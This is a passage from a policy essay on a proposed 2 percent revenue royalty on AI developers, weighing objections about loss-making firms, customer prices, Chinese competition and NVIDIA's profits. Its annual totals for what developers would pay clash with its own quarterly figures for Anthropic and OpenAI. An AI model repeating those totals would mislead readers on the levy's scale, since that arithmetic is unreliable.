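The best objection to a revenue levy is that it charges companies that are losing money and misses profitable ones. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, and a 2 percent levy would have added $200 million to that loss. Anthropic would have owed $339 million, raising its operating loss from $567 million to $906 million. NVIDIA would have paid nothing, although it had $65.3 billion of net income in its latest quarter.

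Investors would have to cover these payments, or the developers would have to spend less on research and computing. Lower spending could delay better models, which might help a Nigerian clinic more than Nigeria's share of the levy would. Investors might also fear that governments would raise the rate once they had a way to collect the levy, and that fear could discourage more investment than the 2 percent itself.

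Customers would probably bear part of the cost. If developers passed on all of it, a $20 subscription would rise to $20.40, in poor countries as well as rich ones. India would then lose overall if its customers spent more than about $3.5 billion a year on the services covered, because they would pay more in higher prices than their government received. For Nigeria, the break-even point is about $1.8 billion.

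Developers also compete with companies that might not pay the levy. CBINEWS reports that business customers are moving more work to cheap Chinese systems. A levy that covered only American companies would give those customers another reason to switch.

The objection about prices is one of the weaker ones, because the effect would be small. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and Nolan's later report show that Anthropic's sales grew tenfold within a year while it was cutting prices. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, almost twice what the royalty would have cost it in the third. The royalty would have added about 2 percent to its quarterly operating expenses of $17.5 billion. A charge this small seems unlikely to decide whether anyone builds the next model, and a maximum rate written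 into the treaty would address much of the fear of later increases.

Charging the levy by place of sale would deal with the competition from Chinese companies. Exempting sales in the poorest countries would protect customers there and cost the fund little.

The objection about who makes the money is harder to answer. One percent of NVIDIA's profit, at its latest quarterly pace, would be $2.6 billion a year, nearly twice what the royalty would collect from all developers combined. Governments could charge developers a lower rate on revenue, perhaps 0.5 percent, and add a charge on the profits of every company in the AI supply chain, including chipmakers and cloud companies. The fund would then receive about $320 million a year from developers even if nobody made a profit, and far more while chip profits lasted. But chip profits depend on investors continuing to cover the losses of the chipmakers'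 customers. NVIDIA is also an American company, so collecting most of the money would still require American consent.
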